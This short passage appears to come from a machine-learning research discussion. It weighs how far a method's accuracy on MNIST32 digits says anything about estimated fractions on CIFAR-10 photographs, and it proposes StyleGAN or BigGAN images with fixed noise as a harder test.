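Digits are easier to model than photographs, so a large error on MNIST32 would be a strong reason to distrust fractions estimated the same way on photographs. But success on MNIST32 wouldn't prove that the method works on CIFAR-10. StyleGAN or BigGAN images with fixed noise and a short code would be a harder test.
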